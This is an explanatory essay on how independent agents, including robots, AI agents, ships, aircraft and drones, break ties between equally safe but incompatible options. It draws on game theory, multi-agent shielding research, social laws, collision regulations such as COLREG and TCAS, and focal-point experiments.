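# How independent agents choose between equally safe but incompatible options

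## Options that are safe alone and unsafe together

In a coordination game, people or machines do well only if their choices fit together. The usual example is driving, where either side of the road works so long as everyone in a country picks the same one. Machines now face such choices. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of cars from Waymo, Tesla and Wayve, which have to share roads, and coding tools in which agents built on different companies' language models work on one program. Some of these interactions produce a tie, a choice between options that are equally good in themselves, where the result depends on what the other agent picks. Agents from separate developers may break a tie in incompatible ways.

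*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes robots that can avoid a collision by swerving left, swerving right or slowing down. They learn by self-play, which means that each robot practises with copies of itself or with partners from the same training run. Some runs happen to settle on left and others on right, and robots from the same run pass one another without trouble. Robots from separate runs crash whenever one has learned to swerve left and the other right, which is the case in half of the pairings on average. A developer who tests a robot only with its training partners will not discover this problem.

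### The corridor game

In a simple game version of the example, two agents meet head-on in a corridor. Each chooses its own left, its own right, or "slow" at the same moment, without exchanging messages. Both receive the same payoff, so they have no conflict of interest. They get 1 if they both choose left or both choose right, and so pass at speed. They get -10 if one chooses left and the other right, and so collide. They get 0.5 if at least one slows. These payoffs are illustrative, chosen to make a collision much worse than a delay.

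| | B: own left | B: own right | B: slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: own left | 1 | -10 | 0.5 |
| A: own right | -10 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A: slow | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. Both-left and both-right are equilibria in this game. If only one agent changes its choice, its payoff drops from 1 to 0.5 for slowing, or to -10 for swerving the other way. Both equilibria give the same payoffs, so agents have no payoff-based reason to prefer one. Both-slow is also an equilibrium, but a weaker one, because an agent that changes its choice alone neither gains nor loses.

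Suppose each agent swerves to a random side. They match half the time, so the expected payoff is 0.5 x 1 + 0.5 x (-10) = -4.5, compared with a certain 0.5 for slowing. A good guess about the partner's side does not help much either. If the partner slows, swerving and slowing both yield 0.5, so the choice depends only on the cases in which the partner swerves. Let p be the chance that a swerving partner picks the same side. The expected payoff of swerving is then p - 10(1 - p), which exceeds 0.5 only when p is above 21/22, or about 95%, so an agent that is 90% sure of its partner's side should still slow down.

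### Why safety belongs to the pair

Separate lists of permitted actions, though a natural way to make agents safe, cannot prevent collisions in the corridor if both lists include left and right. Whether "own left" is safe depends on what the other agent chooses. Because the agents choose independently, their lists allow every combination of an action from one with an action from the other (a Cartesian product), including left with right, which is a collision. Of the nine pairs of choices in the table, seven are safe and two are collisions. The seven safe pairs do not form a Cartesian product, so no two lists can allow exactly those seven.

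*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) addresses this problem for shields, which are programs that check an agent's proposed action and replace it if it is unsafe. A central shield checks all the agents' choices together, so it can block exactly the unsafe combinations. Agents that cannot communicate each need their own shield, and every combination of actions those shields permit must be safe. The paper's algorithm starts from one safe combination and tries adding actions to each agent's permitted list one at a time, rejecting any that would make some combination unsafe.

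In the corridor example, the algorithm can start with only "right" on each agent's list. It rejects adding "left" to A's list because A could then go left while B goes right, and they would collide. Adding "slow" causes no collision, so it stays. The same happens for B, so both agents may keep right or slow down. If the algorithm instead starts with only "slow" on each list and extends A's list first, A gets all three actions and B may only slow down. Melcer and colleagues describe this kind of outcome as giving one agent "right of way".

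| A's list | B's list | Safe pairs kept, out of 7 | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| right, slow | right, slow | 4 | keep right |
| left, slow | left, slow | 4 | keep left |
| left, right, slow | slow | 3 | A has right of way |
| slow | slow | 1 | both always slow |

Every row achieves safety by excluding some safe pairs. A convention, which is a solution that agents follow because they expect the others to follow it, though another would have worked as well, makes the corridor safe in the same way. "Keep right" removes left from both agents' lists, which also excludes the safe pair in which both keep left.

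The lists must also come from the same row. Melcer and colleagues note that the algorithm starts from an arbitrary combination, so its output is not unique. Two developers who ran it separately could get "keep right" and "keep left". Each would have a valid proof that their complete set of shields is safe, but an agent from one set could still collide with an agent from the other.

An agent can avoid relying on its partner by taking only actions that are safe whatever the partner does. In the corridor, that leaves only "slow". *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a smaller example in which this rule excludes the best safe option. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is both choosing 1. The team does best when agent 1 chooses 1 and agent 2 chooses 0, but under the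 rule neither agent may choose 1. If agent 2 promises always to choose 0, agent 1 can safely choose 1. Adalat and colleagues check a whole set of such promises together, because each agent's safety depends on the others keeping theirs.

### Matching and splitting

The corridor game is a matching problem, since the agents must make the same choice. The example with 0 and 1 is close to a splitting problem, where they must make different choices. If 1 means "enter the narrow gap" and 0 means "wait", the agents crash when both enter. When both wait, nobody is hurt but nobody gets through, and if they keep waiting for each other they are in deadlock. One agent can get through safely only if it enters while the other waits.

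Other fields have their own names for the pair. According to a review of her book *The Origins of Unfairness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Cailin O'Connor distinguishes "correlative" coordination problems, where everyone needs to do the same thing, from "complementary" ones, where they need to do different things. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms "coordination" and "coordinated divergence".

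Two agents can pass each other in a corridor if both follow the same instruction, "keep right", so the rule doesn't need to tell them apart. Giving both the same instruction fails at a narrow gap, because they crash if both enter and neither gets through if both wait. A rule can give them different roles only by using some difference between them, such as who arrived first or who is going uphill. In O'Connor's account of human societies, visible categories such as gender serve this purpose, and the resulting conventions are often unfair to one side.

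Identical agents may have no difference they can use to decide who takes which option. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, illustrate this with the XOR game, in which two players choose between two actions and score only if their choices differ. Two copies of a program that never randomises will always choose the same action when given the same input, so they will score zero however long they train. They can solve this by each drawing a random number, announcing it, and taking different roles according to whose number is higher.

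Even then, some rule has to connect the numbers with the roles, since either the higher or the lower number could go first. Bhaskar (1997), in *Breaking the Symmetry*, studied this problem for players who meet repeatedly, randomise at the start and then follow a convention based on the result. When the players have no conflict of interest, several conventions work equally well, so they must also coordinate on which one to use. A slight conflict of interest can help, because it often leaves a single best convention.

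Whether a problem counts as matching or splitting can depend on how the options are described. If A walks north along the corridor, B walks south, and both keep to their own right, A moves east and B moves west. They have matched if the options are left and right, but split if the options are east and west. *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games* (2021) mentions the familiar "pavement tango", in which two walkers keep blocking each other by stepping the same way. They step in the same compass direction, so one moves to their own left and the other to their own right.

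"Keep right" relies on a difference between the agents, that they face opposite ways, but the rule need not mention it. Two robots that approach a doorway side by side face the same way, so "keep right" doesn't help them. The agents must also use the same frame of reference. Suppose two robots meet head-on in a corridor, and one keeps to its own right while the other keeps to the east side. They collide if the first is heading north, because its right is then the east side, but they pass safely if it is heading south, because its right is then the west side.

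Redescribing the options turns a matching game into a splitting game only when there are two options. Ballestero and colleagues count n equilibria in a matching game with n options and n(n - 1) in a splitting game. Both counts are 2 when there are two options, but with five options they are 5 and 20. Two agents that choose at random among five options will therefore split four times out of five.

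### Symmetry, labels and training

A symmetry is a relabelling that leaves a problem unchanged. Swapping "left" and "right" throughout the corridor table gives the same table, but "slow" has no such counterpart. Agents can use the names "left" and "right" to break the tie only if they share those names and have the same preference between them.

*Local Coordination and the Geometry of Social Networks* (2026) considers players who treat two actions alike, so that renaming the actions would not change their behaviour. Without messages, such players can only choose each action with probability one half. In the corridor, such agents swerve left as often as right. When both swerve, their expected payoff is -4.5, so they do best by always slowing.

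A test in *Rational coordination with no communication or conventions* (2017) gives the same result. It replaces each choice in a winning pair with any of its symmetric counterparts and checks whether any resulting combination loses. Both agents choosing slow passes this test, but both choosing right fails. Because left and right are symmetric, both sides are in effect back on each agent's list of options, so one agent could choose left while the other chooses right.

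Self-play training hides this difficulty because it rewards any habit that the partners in one run share. Cross-play tests agents from separate runs or developers together. If half of all runs settle on left and half on right, every corridor agent scores 1 in self-play, but the average in cross-play is -4.5. Tossing coins in the corridor would give the same average, because chance determined each agent's fixed side during training. Zero-shot coordination is the task of making independently produced agents work together at their first meeting, with no joint training.

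In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu and colleagues (2020) tested agents in a game where two players must pull the same lever out of ten. Self-play agents earned the full score of 1.0 with their training partners but failed entirely with agents from other runs. Other-play, a training method designed to avoid arbitrary choices, prevented this failure. Hayler and colleagues record a similar disagreement between language models, in a game where Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 adopted opposite meanings for the same signal.

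The gap does not always appear. *Nocturne* (2022), which introduced a driving simulator, mixed cars from two training runs in each scene, half from each. Across five runs and 100 scenes, the mixture caused no evident coordination problem. But the cars still failed often in scenes that required interaction, and the developers thought that incompatible habits might emerge once the agents became more capable.

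### The place of the problem among AI risks

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use "miscoordination" for failures in which agents share a clear objective but cannot align their behaviour to achieve it. They distinguish it from conflict, where goals differ, and from collusion, where agents cooperate against the wishes of others. In one of their experiments, a model trained on US driving rules moved right for emergency vehicles and a model trained on Indian rules moved left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Because the experimenters built in the disagreement, the results illustrate the mechanism but don't estimate how common it is. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication and reasoning to prevent many such failures, but to help less when agents have only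 a split second to decide. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises companies that deploy several agents to test how the agents interact, even if each has passed its own safety evaluation.

### Four answers

Designers or lawmakers can fix a rule in advance and build it into every agent. Agents can also develop a convention through repeated meetings. A more cautious agent can avoid arbitrary choices and use options, such as slowing, that do not depend on a guess about its partner. Agents can also break the tie when it arises, through a message, a random draw or a visible first move.

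A fixed rule needs an authority or agreement that all the developers will follow. A convention can develop only if the agents meet often enough to learn it and their early mistakes are tolerable. Avoiding arbitrary choices requires a safe fallback, and stopping on a busy road may not be safe. Settling the tie on the spot requires time and signals that both agents interpret the same way. Which method to use also depends on whether the agents are copies of one model or come from different makers, and on how much harm results if only some of them follow the rule.

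## The case for fixing a rule in advance

It is simplest to settle a tie before the agents meet. If all developers have built "keep right" into their agents, each agent enters the corridor sure enough of its partner's side to pass at speed. The agents don't need to exchange messages, predict each other's choices or take extra time as they approach each other.

A common rule also reduces testing. Twenty developers who wanted to test their agents with one another would have to test 190 pairs, and repeat 19 of those tests whenever one agent changed. If they share a rule, someone has to show once that it is safe when everybody follows it. Each developer then checks only its own agent against the rule, for a total of 20 checks.

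### Social laws for machines

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, called such rules social laws. A social law limits what each agent may do. Every programmer obeys it and can assume that the others do too. One of their examples was a plan for members of a Stanford department to individually program about 100 mobile robots in a building there. No single programmer could control all the robots, and the set of robots would change over time. Without common rules, the robots would have to resolve each conflict as it arose, which could overload a central controller or require negotiation at every step. A law that robots keep to the right of the path prevents head-on collisions without a controller or negotiation.

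They tested the idea mathematically on robots that move between the points of a square grid, where two robots at the same point count as a collision. Their first law is for robots that cannot sense one another. All robots move constantly along one winding loop through every point, so they never collide. But a robot on a 100 by 100 grid may need almost 10,000 steps to reach a neighboring point. The law also fixes every move, so the robot's programmer has nothing left to plan.

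The second law is for robots that can detect others one step away. Shoham and Tennenholtz found that simple versions of familiar traffic rules, such as giving way to a robot from the right, soon cause deadlocks. If four robots reach a crossing at once from four sides, for example, each has another on its right, so all four wait. Their law lays a coarser grid of one-way lanes over the original grid, so that only one row and one column lead into each crossing. The robot that arrives first goes first. If two arrive together, the one on the column goes first.

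With further rules for movement inside the squares between the lanes, they proved that robots never collide and can always reach their destinations. On an n by n grid, a trip that would take a lone robot t time units takes at most t + 2n, plus a term that is negligible on large grids. A trip of length n can therefore take up to about three times as long as it would on an empty grid. The result assumes few robots relative to the size of the grid, but it shows that a law can guarantee safety while letting robots choose their own routes.

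Finding a good law can be hard. Shoham and Tennenholtz showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so the known methods can take impractically long on large cases. But designers need to solve the problem only once, before any robot moves, unless the system changes.

Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, note that several useful laws are often available, so the designer has to choose among them. For example, "keep left" would protect the corridor as well as "keep right". The tie remains, but designers can discuss it at leisure before the agents have to act.

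The theory also assumes that agents obey the law. Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that when each agent has a different designer, some of them may consider a law irrational. This is a minor problem in the corridor, where an agent that expects its partner to keep right does best by keeping right too. At a narrow gap, the agent that has to wait might prefer to go first, but if it is sure that the other will enter, it still does better to wait than to crash. When a law requires a real sacrifice, such as returning shared tools after use, an agent can gain by breaking it even if the others obey, so the law may need enforcement.

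### Ranking agents and actions

"Keep right" solves one problem, and designers would need another rule for the narrow gap. In 1996 Boutilier, in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*, described a more general rule for agents that share the same payoffs. All the agents know a ranking of the agents and a ranking of each agent's actions. They then follow the same steps:

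1. List the joint actions (one action for each agent) that give the highest payoff.
2. Sort the list as a dictionary sorts words, with the first-ranked agent's action as the first letter, the second-ranked agent's action as the second letter, and so on.
3. Take the first joint action on the sorted list, and carry out your own part of it.

This is a lexicographic convention, named for dictionary order. In the corridor game, suppose A ranks before B and the actions rank right, left, slow. Two of the nine joint actions, both right and both left, give the highest payoff of 1. Both right comes first, so each agent keeps right. If "slow" ranked first, the result would be the same, because no pair that includes "slow" reaches the highest payoff. The order of the agents does not matter here either.

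The order of the ranking matters at the narrow gap, where the two best joint actions are "A enters, B waits" and "A waits, B enters". Ranking the agents distinguishes them even if they are otherwise identical. If A ranks before B and "enter" before "wait", A goes first. Swapping the agents in the ranking makes B go first.

Agreeing on the rankings is not enough, because a tie-breaking rule works only if both agents recognise the tie. Suppose a small error in A's software puts the payoff for both-left at 1.001 instead of 1. A then finds a single best joint action and goes left. B finds a tie, applies the ranking and goes right, and they collide. Rounding payoffs to the same precision would make such failures rarer, but two close estimates can still round to different values.

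### Ships that meet head-on

The 1972 international collision regulations for ships, known as COLREG, contain a working version of the corridor rule. When two power-driven vessels meet on opposite or nearly opposite courses and risk colliding, each must turn to starboard (right), so that they pass with their port (left) sides facing each other. *COLREGS Rule 14 Head-on Situation*, a guide from the ship insurer Steamship Mutual, reprints the rule.

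A crew treats a meeting as head-on if the other ship is ahead or nearly ahead and, at night, its masthead lights appear nearly in line or both of its coloured sidelights are visible. If the crew is in doubt, it must assume that the meeting is head-on. It then turns to starboard. The rule gives both ships the same instruction, so the crews need not agree on which of them has priority.

When two power-driven ships cross, the ship that has the other on its starboard side must keep clear, and the second ship should hold its course and speed. A ship that overtakes must keep clear of the ship ahead. Under the US inland rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), a crew that is unsure whether it is overtaking must assume that it is, and therefore must keep clear. Under the same rules, an overtaking ship keeps that status until the encounter is over, so a later change in the angle between the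 ships does not make it a crossing ship.

These rules also tolerate some disagreement about which one applies. Suppose ship X has ship Y slightly to starboard, and Y has X slightly to port. Under the crossing rule, X gives way, normally by turning to starboard, while Y holds its course. Under the head-on rule, both turn to starboard. X therefore normally turns to starboard under either rule, and that turn is compatible with Y either holding its course or turning to starboard.

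The danger is greater when each ship has the other slightly to starboard. One crew may expect to pass safely on that side and turn to port for more room, while the other treats the meeting as head-on and turns to starboard. The Andrea Doria and the Stockholm collided in 1956 after making these turns.

Crews also have to know which set of rules applies. NOAA's *Navigation Rules* (2026), an official US compilation, prints the international and inland rules together and marks where they differ. The inland head-on rule, for instance, lets crews agree on a different way to pass, and the fixed rule applies if they don't.

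### Aircraft that must move apart vertically

Two aircraft on a collision course can avoid each other if one climbs and the other descends, so this is a splitting problem. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) solves it with equipment on each aircraft. *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic* (Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar) describes the system as the worldwide standard for crewed aircraft. It protects only against aircraft with a transponder, a radio device that answers electronic queries.

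When both aircraft carry TCAS II, the units coordinate as follows:

1. Each unit queries nearby transponders and uses the replies to track the other aircraft's distance and altitude.
2. When a unit predicts a dangerous approach, it prepares an instruction for its own pilot, called a resolution advisory. The direction of the instruction, up or down, is its "sense".
3. If the other unit has already sent its choice, the unit normally takes the opposite sense. If not, it compares climbing with descending and chooses mainly by the vertical separation that each would give.
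4. The unit sends its choice to the other aircraft as a restriction. A unit that has chosen to pass above tells the other not to pass above.
5. If both units choose the same sense before either message arrives, the one with the higher Mode S address reverses its choice.

Mode S is the transponder standard that carries these messages. Welch (1983) described its air-to-air link as the means of coordinating escape manoeuvres between TCAS II aircraft. Under SASO's *SADC Aviation Safety Organization Regulations*, which cover southern Africa, a restriction remains active if it arrived within the last six seconds and the sender has not cancelled it, so an old message cannot constrain a unit indefinitely.

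The Mode S address is a unique 24-bit number that identifies an aircraft. Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude and their collision-avoidance units both choose to climb at the same instant. The unit with the lower address keeps its choice, and the other changes to a descent. Because the addresses are unique, this rule always determines which unit changes.

As at Shoham and Tennenholtz's crossings, the system lets the earlier arrival decide and uses a fixed ranking only when both act at once. It also relies on messages, so it partly settles the tie during the encounter. But engineers fixed the meaning of the messages and the response to a clash long before the aircraft met.

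Even a good coordination rule can fail if a pilot does not follow it. In the 2002 collision over Überlingen, one crew followed TCAS and the other followed an air traffic controller. Zeitlin and colleagues discuss a weakness that European analysts reported in TCAS's ability to reverse an instruction during an encounter. According to a booklet by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, TCAS version 7.1 improved this ability for "vertical chase" situations, in which both aircraft move up or down together.

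Engineers can improve the rest of a system while keeping its coordination rule fixed. ACAS X, a newer family of collision avoidance systems, uses different decision software from TCAS. *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, from the United Nations' aviation agency (ICAO), describes ACAS X as fully interoperable with TCAS version 7.1. An aircraft with the new system can therefore coordinate with one that has the old system.

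### Keeping to one side and giving way on roads

Road traffic uses both types of rule. Keeping to one side is a matching rule. A driver who crosses from Britain to France has to switch sides, so the rule works only if everyone on a given road knows which country's law applies.

When two cars reach a crossing at the same time, one has to wait. In many countries that drive on the right, a driver at a junction without signs or lights gives way to a car from the right. Suppose one car is heading north and the other is heading west. The westbound car is on the northbound driver's right, so the northbound driver waits and the westbound driver goes.

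Game theorists call such a difference an uncorrelated asymmetry. Both sides can observe it, but it is unrelated to what either gains or loses. Being on the right does not make a driver's journey more urgent or a collision less harmful. The same is true of having the higher Mode S address, and of a ship's position in the crossing rule.

A right-of-way rule based on position is useful because position is irrelevant to the payoffs. A rule that gave priority to the driver in the greater hurry might save time overall, but each driver would have to know how urgent the other's journey was, and both would have a reason to exaggerate. Position is visible and hard to fake. The drawback is that the rule sometimes makes the more urgent driver wait, which is one reason road laws make exceptions for ambulances.

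Giving way to the right can still fail with four cars, as it does with four robots. When three cars arrive together at a four-way junction, one has no car on its right and can start. When four arrive together, each has a car on its right, so none can start and the drivers need another rule or a signal.

### What a rule needs in order to work

Each of these rules depends on some agreement that exists before the encounter.

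| Rule | Labels both sides share | What they must detect | What they must read the same way | Who sets the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boutilier's ranking | Names and ranks of agents and actions | Which agents are involved | The payoffs, including any ties | The designers |
| Head-on rule at sea | Port and starboard | A ship ahead or nearly ahead | Whether they risk a head-on collision | States, through an international convention |
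| TCAS II | Up, down and aircraft addresses | The other aircraft's transponder | The messages about direction | ICAO and national regulators |
| Keeping to one side | Left and right | Oncoming traffic | Which country's law applies | National governments |
| Giving way to the right | Left and right | Traffic from the side | Whether signs or lights change the priority | National governments |

A shared label can be the easiest of these to provide. Port and starboard, for example, depend only on the ship's own direction, so a crew can find them without a compass or a message. Agreeing on the type of encounter is harder, because each side observes it from its own position and with its own instruments.

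An authority has to make one version of the rule known to everyone. In aviation, ICAO sets the standard and states write it into their own law. SLCAA's *Surveillance and Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024), the version from Sierra Leone's regulator, incorporates ICAO's amendments 1 to 91 and defines the aircraft address as a unique combination of 24 bits. Robots in warehouses or coding tools from different companies may have no such authority. If so, one developer's choice of "keep right" gives no assurance to anyone outside that company.

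### The rules for autonomous ships

Regulators now have to decide whether machines should follow the rules written for human crews or have their own. For ships, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), a United Nations agency, has chosen the existing collision regulations, known as COLREG. Its Maritime Safety Committee adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) in May 2026. The code says that an autonomous ship should comply with COLREG and that its navigation system should be able to act under those regulations to prevent collisions. It also says that avoiding one collision should not create another intolerable risk. The navigation chapter sets no separate order of priority between autonomous and crewed ships.

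An autonomous ship that meets a crewed ship head-on should therefore turn to starboard, as a human crew would. The other crew can then act without first finding out whether a person or a computer is in control. If the IMO had given autonomous ships their own priority, crews would have had to find this out in every encounter.

The code took effect on 1 July 2026 and covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). It is voluntary, but IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) says that these ships will also have to comply with IMO's mandatory instruments. The IMO plans to adopt a mandatory code by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032. Several delegations considered this timetable unrealistic and suggested that the mandatory code take effect in 2036, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime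 Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*.

### The proposed rules for drones

The FAA has proposed a more complicated arrangement for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. Its proposal of August 2025, known as Part 108, would give these drones presumptive right of way over crewed aircraft. FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice from January 2026, lists four exceptions. The drone would not have this priority if the crewed aircraft:

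- broadcasts its position through a system called ADS-B Out or an approved alternative;
- is in Class B or C airspace, the controlled airspace around busier airports;
- is taking off from or landing at an airport or heliport; or
- is over an area in the highest category of population density.

Priority under this rule depends partly on which side can detect the other. A drone can receive an aircraft's broadcast position and move away. The proposal would require drones to detect non-broadcasting aircraft only in Class B and C airspace and over the most densely populated areas. Elsewhere, the pilot of a non-broadcasting aircraft would have to notice the drone in time and yield to it.

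More than half of the roughly 3,100 public comments discussed right of way. Critics told the FAA that different rules for different areas would cause confusion, and many raised practical concerns about making crewed aircraft yield to drones. Others preferred to require all crewed aircraft at low altitude to broadcast their position, which would simplify the priority rule but impose a cost on aircraft owners. A smaller group argued that drone operators should bear more of the cost.

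The proposed rule could fail if a pilot's transmitter breaks without the pilot noticing. The pilot would expect drones to yield, but a drone that receives no signal would proceed as if it had priority, so neither would give way. In its notice, the FAA asks whether alternative devices can warn the user when they stop working, and what the disadvantages of requiring such a warning would be.

The rule is not yet final. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December 2026 that it was still under federal review, with a legal deadline of 7 December. Ryan also reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning to prevent collisions between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

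### Encounters that nobody foresaw

The main objection to fixed rules is that the people who write them cannot foresee every encounter, so agents in a situation the rules don't cover still have to guess. COLREG partly allows for this by letting a crew depart from the rules when that is necessary to avoid immediate danger. This exception is sensible, but it makes the crew's next move harder for others to predict.

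A general ordering answers much of the objection because it does not depend on a list of situations. With 24-bit addresses, there are about 141 trillion possible pairs of aircraft, but nobody had to decide in advance which aircraft in each pair should reverse, because comparing their addresses always gives an answer. Boutilier's rule likewise applies to any shared-payoff problem with a finite set of joint actions, even one its designers never imagined, provided that the agents can find the best joint actions and rank them in the same way.

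That condition is hardest to meet when the actions are new. Designers could tell agents to rank unfamiliar actions alphabetically, but this fails if one agent labels an action "swerve left" and another labels it "left turn". A hash-based tie-breaking rule, which ranks options by numbers computed with a fixed formula, also requires both agents to describe the options in the same way.

A ranking can also work badly when the same agents meet often. Shoham and Tennenholtz considered numbering the robots and letting them move in turn, but rejected the idea because robots could block one another, each robot's travel time would grow with the number of robots, and adding or removing robots could mean reprogramming the system. Robots can avoid most of the waiting for turns if the first to arrive goes first and a fixed priority applies only when they arrive simultaneously. Aviation avoids the reprogramming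 because each new aircraft receives an address from a large common supply, and existing TCAS units can already compare that address with their own.

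## The case for conventions that grow from experience

No body like ICAO sets rules for pedestrians, but they rarely walk into one another. Many people think agents don't need a rule-maker either. Agents can base a first guess on whatever stands out in the situation, then repeat what worked.

### Options that stand out

The economist Thomas Schelling asked students when and where they would meet a stranger in New York City if the two could not talk beforehand. Any place and time would do if both people chose it, but the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Station. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling called such an option a focal point, meaning one that stands out to all parties so that they can pick it without communicating.

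An option may stand out to one group but not another. *A notion of prominence for games* (2021) cites earlier work in which colours, relative sizes and simple shapes stand out to everyone, while the prominence of other features depends on culture. It also suggests that a label's prominence is correlated with how often it appears in large collections of text, such as Google Books.

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), explained how a solution can last once people have found it. A past success stands out the next time they face the same problem. Each person expects the others to repeat it and so does best by repeating it too, and each repetition strengthens everyone's expectation.

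One of Lewis's examples came from his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone service sometimes cut off calls. If both people redialled, they got a busy signal, and if both waited, nobody called. By convention, the original caller redialled. The convention solves this splitting problem by using a difference that both people already know about, which is who made the original call. A convention that the other person redials would have worked as well.

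### How reliably people find focal points

Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) write in *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* that prominent labels are very effective when players have no conflict of interest. They cite experiments by Schelling, by Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), and by several later teams.

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested what happens when the players' interests differ slightly. In an unpaid version, each player chose between Chicago's famous Sears Tower and the little-known AT&T Building across the street, and both scored only if they chose the same building. A paid version used the labels X and Y, with X the more prominent. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* reports how often players chose the prominent label. The last column below is calculated from those figures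 for players paired at random.

| Prominent label | Payoffs if both choose it (player 1, player 2) | Player 1 chooses it | Player 2 chooses it | Pairs that match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sears Tower | 100, 100 | 90% | 90% | 82% |
| Sears Tower | 100, 101 | 61% | 58% | 52% |
| Sears Tower | 100, 110 | 50% | 47% | 50% |
| X | 5, 5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| X | 5, 5.1 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| X | 5, 6 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
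| X | 5, 10 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

In the unequal games, which player earned more from a match depended on the label they both chose. A 1% difference in payoffs was enough to reduce matches on Sears Tower to about the rate that coin tosses would give. In the game with payoffs of 5 and 5.1, player 1 slightly preferred Y and player 2 slightly preferred X. Most players chose the label their partner preferred, and they matched less often than if they had tossed coins. When the difference was larger, most players chose the label they preferred themselves, and they still failed to match more than half the time.

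The payoffs in the corridor game are equal, so the more encouraging rows apply. Even in those rows, 90% reliability is below the roughly 95% needed to make swerving worthwhile, so a focal point can be reliable enough for meeting a friend but not for avoiding a crash.

Real robots will often have slightly unequal payoffs, for example because one side of a corridor is shorter for A and longer for B. They may also not know each other's payoffs. Isoni and colleagues tested whether this ignorance helps people rely on labels. Two players claimed discs on a table and earned nothing if both claimed the same disc, so "take the nearer one" could serve as a focal point. Players who knew only their own payoffs coordinated no better than players who could see the conflict. When neither player knew the exact payoffs, the nearer disc was a more useful guide, but less useful than in games without conflict.

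### Randomising until something works

Agents without shared labels for their options can create such labels by meeting repeatedly. Crawford and Haller (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, analysed players who use the history of their own game as a focal point. With two options, both players choose at random until they match, then repeat the choice that matched. The first match takes two rounds on average.

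Two players can match sooner with three options than with two. They match in the first round with probability 1/3. If they don't, only one option remains that neither has tried, and they can match by both choosing it in the second round. The average is therefore 5/3 rounds.

Agents in the corridor lose a lot in these early rounds. If two agents swerve at random until they match, they collide once on average. A collision leaves them 10.5 worse off than slowing down, and each later encounter leaves them 0.5 better off. They therefore need about 22 encounters to do as well as if they had always slowed.

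More cautious agents can establish a precedent with fewer collisions. Suppose each agent slows 90% of the time and otherwise swerves to a random side. When one swerves, the other is usually slowing, so they avoid a collision and both see which side was chosen. If they treat that side as their precedent, they need five or six encounters on average to establish it, with one collision for every 37 precedents. Crawford and Haller likewise found cases in which players sometimes choose a worse option early on to try to create a useful precedent.

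Goyal and Janssen object that this account of how conventions arise already assumes one. Several learning rules are equally good, so the players need to share a rule before they can learn together. They also need the same frame of reference. Suppose A walks north and passes B safely along the east wall, on A's right. If A is walking south when they next meet, A may repeat "keep right" while B repeats "I take the west wall", and they collide even though both have followed the precedent.

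People do not always learn optimally either. *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games* found evidence of optimal learning only when the task made few mental demands and players had limited information. Irrelevant information and complex tasks could prevent it, and players did not always use the best strategy even when only one strategy was best.

### How a population tips to one side

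Most drivers who meet on a road have never met before, so they have no shared history to repeat. In 1993 the economist Peyton Young showed how a whole population can still learn a convention. In Young's model, adaptive play, agents meet in changing pairs. Each agent looks at a sample of past encounters and chooses the best reply to the behaviour in that sample, though it occasionally makes a mistake. The agents need not reason about one another's expectations.

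In a hypothetical town, each walker looks at three recent choices by other people, picked at random, and takes the side that most of them took, without slowing down. If 60% of recent choices were "right", the chance that at least two of the three were "right" is 3 x 0.6² x 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648, so about 65% of walkers keep right in the next round. Repeating the calculation gives 72%, 80%, 90%, 97% and then more than 99%. If 60% of the initial choices had been "left", the town would have settled on the left just as quickly.

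Mistakes rarely undo the result. Suppose people keep right 98% of the time and err the other 2%. A sample of three will have a majority for the left only if it contains at least two errors, which happens about once in 850 samples. The town will therefore keep right for a long time. A rare cluster of errors can eventually tip it to the left, where it will also stay for a long time.

Because left and right have equal payoffs, neither has an advantage in the long run. When two conventions have different payoffs, Young's model usually predicts that one will prevail almost all the time if mistakes are rare. With two options, the one that prevails is the one that does better against a partner who is equally likely to choose either. This may be a safe convention with a low payoff.

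### Which side pedestrians take

Pedestrians have side preferences that differ between regions. *Collective Information Processing and Pattern Formation in swarms, flocks and crowds* (2010) reports that pedestrians in continental Europe more often form lanes on the right, while those in Japan and Korea walk on the left. It attributes the difference to learning. Someone who avoids a collision by moving right is more likely to move right the next time, so a small majority that arises by chance grows.

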